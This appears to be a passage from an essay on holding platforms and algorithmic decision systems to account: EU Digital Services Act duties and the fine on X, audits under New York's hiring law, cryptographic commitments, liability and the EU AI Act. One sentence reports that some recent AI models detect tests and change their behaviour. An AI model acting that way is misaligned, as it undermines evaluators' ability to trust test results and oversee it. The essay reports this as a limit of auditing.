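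Studies of what people see remain necessary. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) describes research showing that X's feed prioritises engagement and gives people more of what angers them, especially people who say they are Democrats. It is unclear why the parties differ. Such research can establish that a problem exists, and code can help locate its cause, perhaps in the selection of candidate posts or in the ranking weights. The cause matters for legal responsibility because platforms in Europe and America have some protection from liability for what users post, but that protection does not necessarily cover the platforms' own design decisions.

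X has also tested a tool called Under the Hood, which lets users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their posts in the past month. The test covered a random group of accounts that were at least a year old. For an author whose audience has suddenly disappeared, one line showing a spam label is more useful than all the published code, but she still needs someone at X to consider her objection.

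### What European law makes platforms disclose

X published its code voluntarily, so it can choose what to leave out. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes duties that a platform cannot drop when they become inconvenient. The strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The act gives different information to different people:

- **Users** must be able to read, in plain language, the main factors that determine what a platform recommends and why some matter more than others. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that is not based on profiling. If a platform restricts someone's post for breaking the law or its rules, including by making it less visible, it must tell her why.
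- **The public** must be able to search an archive of advertisements that shows what each one said, who paid for it, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached.
- **Researchers** can get access to data that is already public. Those whom a national regulator has vetted can also request internal data to study risks to society, such as effects on elections or children.
- **The European Commission**, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, can demand explanations of how a recommender system works.

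None of these provisions requires a platform to publish source code, but the act does not rule out a researcher's request for it. Bekavac and Mayer present their 13 gaps as a list of things to ask for.

A platform can easily satisfy the duty to give plain-language explanations without revealing much. It could write that it ranks posts by how likely people are to interact with them. That sentence would have been true of X both in 2023, when it multiplied subscribers' scores by 4, and in 2025, when the effect of the subscriber badge had become impossible to see.

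The right to reasons covers a reply that X marks as spam and scores zero, but not an ordinary post that gets a low score because Phoenix predicted that few people would like it, even if the effect on the author is the same. Someone outside the EU may have no such right in either case.

The advertising archive and access to data are more promising because they let outsiders check a platform's conduct without relying on the platform's own account of it. If a campaign group pays for misleading advertisements aimed at pensioners, a journalist can find them in a working archive without knowing anything about the code that delivered them.

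### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the act. It had opened its investigation two years earlier and announced preliminary findings in July 2024. The decision covered three breaches:

1. The blue checkmark deceived people, because it looked like proof of identity but anyone could buy one.
2. The advertising archive was slow and hard to use, and lacked important information such as the content of an advertisement and the organisation paying for it.
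3. X obstructed researchers, for example by prohibiting them from collecting public data automatically.

None of the three concerned how X ranks posts. X had published hundreds of thousands of lines of code that no law required it to publish, but had failed to provide the advertising records and data that the law did require. The code was less of a risk to X in one respect, because without data on what people saw, researchers can seldom prove that a design choice in the code harmed anyone.

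The Commission gave X 60 working days to explain how it would stop the checkmark from deceiving people, and 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing the archive and researchers' access. A board of national regulators then has a month to comment on the plan, and the Commission has another month to decide whether it is good enough and set a deadline for carrying it out. If X does not comply, it may have to pay further penalties for each day of delay.

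Under this procedure, the Commission can reject X's plan and fine it again. A public code release carries no such means of enforcement, so X can ignore a programmer who finds a fault in its code and writes about it. The plan also has to change something that outsiders can test, since researchers can apply for data and see whether they receive it.

X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026, arguing that the Commission's investigation was superficial and had violated X's right to defend itself. The court can review how the Commission uses its powers, which is a reasonable safeguard when the Commission regulates a company that carries political speech. A challenge does not automatically suspend a decision, so X cannot postpone the required changes merely by going to court.

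But the process is slow compared with how quickly platforms change their software. Between the opening of the case and the first anniversary of the fine, X replaced its ranking system, changed its weights many times and started using Grok to label posts. The Commission is separately investigating X's recommender system, which X may no longer use by the time the Commission reaches a decision. Dated copies of the code, the weights and the trained model would let it establish what X was running at the time. Bekavac and Mayer recommend that platforms publish updated versions as the live system changes, but requiring platforms to store copies for the regulator would serve this purpose without making them public.

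### TikTok and the move towards design

TikTok avoided a similar fine over its own advertising archive by making binding promises, which the Commission accepted on the day it penalised X. TikTok promised to show advertisements in full, update the archive within 24 hours and disclose how advertisers target people. This was an ordinary disclosure case, so TikTok could settle it by disclosing more.

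The other case against TikTok is harder to settle that way. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's app was addictive by design. It objected to the app's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender system. It suggested that TikTok would have to disable endless scrolling over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommendations. By November European regulators were demanding that TikTok change its feed. Even a clear description of the feed would not satisfy that demand, because the complaint is about the feed's effects on users, who may already understand how it works.

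The act, however, has always required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks created by their design, and the finding about X's checkmark was already about design, so regulators have not switched from one kind of rule to another. Disclosure cases probably came first because they are easier to prove. An investigator can open an advertising archive and see that the payer's name is missing, but needs evidence about how people use a feed to show that it is addictive, and much of that evidence is held only by the platform.

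Some design changes are easy to verify. If TikTok has to interrupt people after an hour, anyone can check by using the app for that long. Changes inside the recommender system are harder to verify. Suppose a regulator orders a platform to halve the ranking weight on expected viewing time. The platform could comply exactly, and people might still spend as long on the app because other predictions, such as the chance of a like, favour the same videos. Li and Gao's simulation gives some reason to worry about this, since changing X's weights barely affected which sources gained attention.

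A regulator would do better to specify an outcome, such as less use by children late at night, and require the platform to test its changes on randomly chosen groups of users. The platform would then have to hand over the test results, which are much easier to interpret than its code.

Power over design also carries a risk that disclosure rules mostly avoid. A government that can order changes to a feed can influence what people read, and might prefer that they see less criticism of it. Compulsory breaks raise little concern because they treat all videos alike. A rule that reduces the reach of unreliable news sources is more dangerous, because someone has to decide which sources are unreliable. Li and Gao's gate avoids that decision by using only predicted reactions, although anyone choosing its threshold would know which kinds of source were likely to lose reach.

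## Ways to hold owners to account without full understanding

A regulator can measure how many children use TikTok late at night without understanding why its feed keeps them awake. Auditors, courts and legislators have other methods that work on opaque systems, but each leaves some obstacle to accountability in place. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four such obstacles in 1996, when almost all software still followed rules that people had written. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) applies her list to learned models.

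### Four barriers to accountability

Nissenbaum calls one barrier to accountability "many hands". Suppose a bank's model refuses too many young applicants. One company collected the data, another trained the model, a third adapted it, and the bank set the approval threshold. Each can plausibly say the fault arose elsewhere. Disclosure helps if it shows who made which choice, but publishing the model's parameters would not show that.

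Another barrier is the belief that bugs are inevitable, so nobody is to blame for them. Learned models make this excuse more convincing, because any statistical model gets some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. When it misses a tumour, its makers can reply that they expected errors in 6% of cases. But somebody decided that 6% was acceptable. Whether that decision was reasonable depends on the standard of care we expect, so publishing the error rate doesn't settle it.

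People also use the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Disclosure can expose the human choices behind an output, but it can also keep the debate focused on the software.

The final barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products, while their licence terms deny responsibility for the damage those products do. Transparency does nothing to remove this barrier, because a disclaimer protects the company just as well after people have read it.

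### Comparing results across groups

Outcome testing compares what happens to different groups, without examining how the system works. In American hiring, the usual measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, which is a rule of thumb, regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that the tool disadvantages the group.

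Like any comparison of approval rates, the ratio is a cruder measure than an error profile. A low ratio doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, and a tool with a high ratio could still choose the wrong women even if it advances the right number.

Missing data can also make the ratio almost meaningless. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants succeeded, and *x* further applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in the range

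s / (n + x) ≤ rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose 50 more people applied in the example without giving their sex, and the men's rate stayed at 50%. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 40/150 and their ratio 0.53. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 90/150 and the ratio 1.2. It's unlikely that all 50 were women, but the reported 0.8 is much less certain than it looks.

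European owners often have no data on ethnicity. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a partial workaround, tried on a system belonging to DUO, the Dutch student finance agency. A program sorts similar cases into clusters without using ethnicity and looks for clusters that fare unusually badly. An investigator then has to find out who is in them.

### How much an auditor can see

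An auditor can do more than compare results if the owner provides enough access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters and internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as training data, documentation and the owner's own test results.

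Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Suppose a model fails badly on one input in 100,000. An auditor who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. If she has the model's parameters, she can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards failing, and use those changes to search for failures instead of trying inputs at random. She can also retrain a copy of the model to see whether it has hidden abilities.

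The owner's documents may matter more for accountability than the system's parameters. For example, the record of an internal test that found the problem a year earlier shows what the owner knew, which no one could learn by querying the system.

Owners object that giving auditors deep access would leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the owner's premises, or through an interface where they can run tests on the parameters without receiving a copy. But when access is confidential, the public has to trust the auditor, whom the owner often chooses and pays.

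Some recent models detect tests and change their behaviour, which weakens any assurance based on testing. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to parameters does not solve this problem.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias by race and sex within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law is a good field test of holding owners to account without fully understanding their systems.

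For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for employers' audits and notices as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached another way. Two employers could buy identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. When Wright and colleagues contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them, which outsiders can't check. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because the absence of an audit doesn't show whether an employer obeyed the law.

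Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The city's law sets no minimum impact ratio, so a tool that scores 0.5 can be legal under it, but publishing that score could help a rejected candidate sue under federal discrimination law. Withholding the audit costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost far more. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

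Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios, of which only nine (2.3%) were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and reported that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The results differ partly because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. Wright and colleagues' ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of the reports would contain at least one.

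The quality of the audits is a bigger worry. In 83% of them, race or sex data was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible values and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share would fall to 28%. Some audits used invented test data, and in at least one the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so its results did not measure how the tool treats people.

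The law permits much of this. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law also places its duties on employers, although most of them lease the software from a supplier that controls the model and its training data. The problem of many hands arises again here, and the city made it worse by regulating the party that knows least about the software.

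Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department relied on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

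The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It now has a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a new data-analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department asks. But the department's most prominent work so far concerns prices and subscriptions. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the hiring law when they published in 2025.

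New York's experience is therefore a poor test of what a strict audit can achieve, since the city rarely required one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws make employers file every audit with the regulator, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old versions. That would make audits easier to find, but a city that wants them to change anything also needs to set a standard for which results are unacceptable.

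### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

An audit shows how a system behaved when the auditor looked. It can't show that the owner used the same system the next day, or that it made no exceptions for friends. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose using cryptography for this. The method lets an owner prove that it followed one fixed rule without revealing the rule. Lender A could use it like this:

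1. Before it takes applications, the lender joins its rule to a long random number and puts both through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of characters. It publishes the string, which is called a commitment.
2. It decides each application with the rule and tells the applicant what data it used.
3. With each decision it issues a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to her data, gives that result.
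4. The applicant, or a charity acting for her, checks the proof with ordinary software.
5. If there is a dispute, a court can order the lender to hand over the rule and the random number, and check that they produce the published string.

The lender can't change its rule afterwards, because finding a second rule that gives the same string is practically impossible. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the rule. Without it, a rival with a laptop could hash all 36,000 combinations of 100 debt limits, 10 lengths of employment and 36 payment windows almost instantly.

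A simple game shows how a zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. You want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again, and you say whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers he is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

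The technique suits cases where people suspect favouritism or a secret change of rules. Kroll and colleagues apply it to the American visa lottery, whose entrants cannot check that the draw was random. A similar proof could show that X runs the ranking code it publishes, although proving the output of a large neural network takes far more computing power than producing it.

But a consistent rule can still be unfair. The government could have proved that Robodebt averaged everybody's income in the same way. An owner can prove further properties, for example that its rule never uses a postcode, but somebody has to decide which properties to demand. The proof also assumes that the data is correct. If the lender has wrongly recorded a missed payment, the applicant will receive a valid proof even though the decision is wrong.

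### Making the owner pay for what it cannot explain

Someone who sues for damages normally has to prove that the defendant was at fault, and opacity makes that very hard. Under strict liability, the owner pays for the harm whether or not anyone can show fault, so a court need not find out which of the many people involved made the mistake. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for those best placed to prevent the harm, because it gives them a reason to take great care.

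Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 200 people a year and costs each of them £500, or £100,000 in all. A second review of refusals would halve the errors and cost £30,000. If only one victim in 20 can prove fault, the lender expects to pay £5,000 in damages, and the review would save it only £2,500, so it won't do one. If it has to compensate every victim, the review saves £50,000 and is worth doing, even if the lender never learns why its model makes mistakes.

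Most of those 200 people would never claim, because a wrongful refusal looks the same as a justified one. A court would also have to decide which refusals were wrong. Strict liability works best for harms that are easy to recognise, such as a car crash, and owners of decision systems seldom cause such harms.

A milder approach is to reverse the burden of proof, so the owner pays unless it can show its system worked properly. This is roughly the opposite of the English presumption that computers are reliable. It puts the burden on the party with the records, and an owner that kept none will usually lose.

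The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. If a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not apply to a refused loan or a cancelled benefit. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people sue over AI but dropped it in 2025.

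### Protecting the people who know

Employees sometimes know what is wrong long before outsiders do, as the lawyers who advised against Robodebt did. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) proposes codes of conduct and impact statements for companies, along with better protection for whistleblowers. Codes and impact statements depend heavily on the company's goodwill, but whistleblowing doesn't, and it can bring out hidden information without abolishing trade secrecy. Since 2016, American law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't protect an employee who reveals a scoring rule they think is cruel but legal, and when a model has learned its rules from data, there may be no employee who knows what is wrong with them.

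### The European AI Act

The AI Act combines several of these methods. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that score people for credit or decide who gets public benefits, but not the ranking systems of social media platforms.

Article 13 requires the provider to make a system clear enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy, its known risks and how to oversee it. This information goes to the bank, not to the applicant. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by a decision the right to have the deployer clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

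The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed Articles 13 and 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits. Article 86 kept its original date, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments also postponed the rules that define those systems. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 yet. For now, applicants have to rely mainly on the older right to an explanation in data protection law.

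The duty of human oversight may achieve little, because people often accept AI advice when it is wrong.

 

An overseer can also become a scapegoat. Cooper and colleagues describe how manufacturers blame users for accidents with automated products, as Tesla has done over its Autopilot feature. A bank could likewise blame a clerk who had the power to override its model but only 40 seconds to do so.

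Enforcement of the EU AI Act is also uncertain. Rost notes that providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and that only biometric identification systems require outside assessment. By early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had named both national authorities the act requires.

### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque systems apply a double standard. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain, and the reasons people give for their decisions are often incomplete or wrong. We accept it when officials explain their decisions by their beliefs and aims, so we should accept explanations at a similar level from machines. Demanding more could keep us from using systems that decide better than people do.

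New York's law gives this objection some support. An employer must publish impact ratios for its software, but no law makes it publish them for the recruiters who would otherwise read the applications.

One reply is that officials can be held to account without anyone knowing how they think. A lawyer can cross-examine them, a tribunal can overrule them and an employer can dismiss them, but none of this works on a model. Scale also matters, since a caseworker who misunderstands income averaging harms her own claimants, while Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people. But some scrutiny is easier with machines. A lender can run an application through its model twice, changing only the postcode, but it can't make a loan officer forget an applicant and decide again.

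These replies justify testing machines more thoroughly than people, but they don't justify demanding a complete account of every parameter, and Zerilli and colleagues are right about that. Their argument also supports testing people more thoroughly, because an employer that can calculate impact ratios for its software could calculate them for its recruiters.

### Does everything still depend on disclosure?

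Another objection is that none of these methods replaces transparency. Outcome testing needs data on results, auditors need access, and a cryptographic proof is useless unless the owner publishes its commitment first. Cooper and colleagues accept that transparency is necessary to identify who is responsible, but not sufficient to hold them accountable.

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. A court can order compensation without seeing the code, but the claimant has to know that a system was involved and who owned it. The owner can give much of the remaining information to a regulator or an auditor in confidence.

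Many people do not get even that minimum. If an employer in New York decides that the law does not apply to its hiring program, a job seeker rejected by the program may never learn that one was used.
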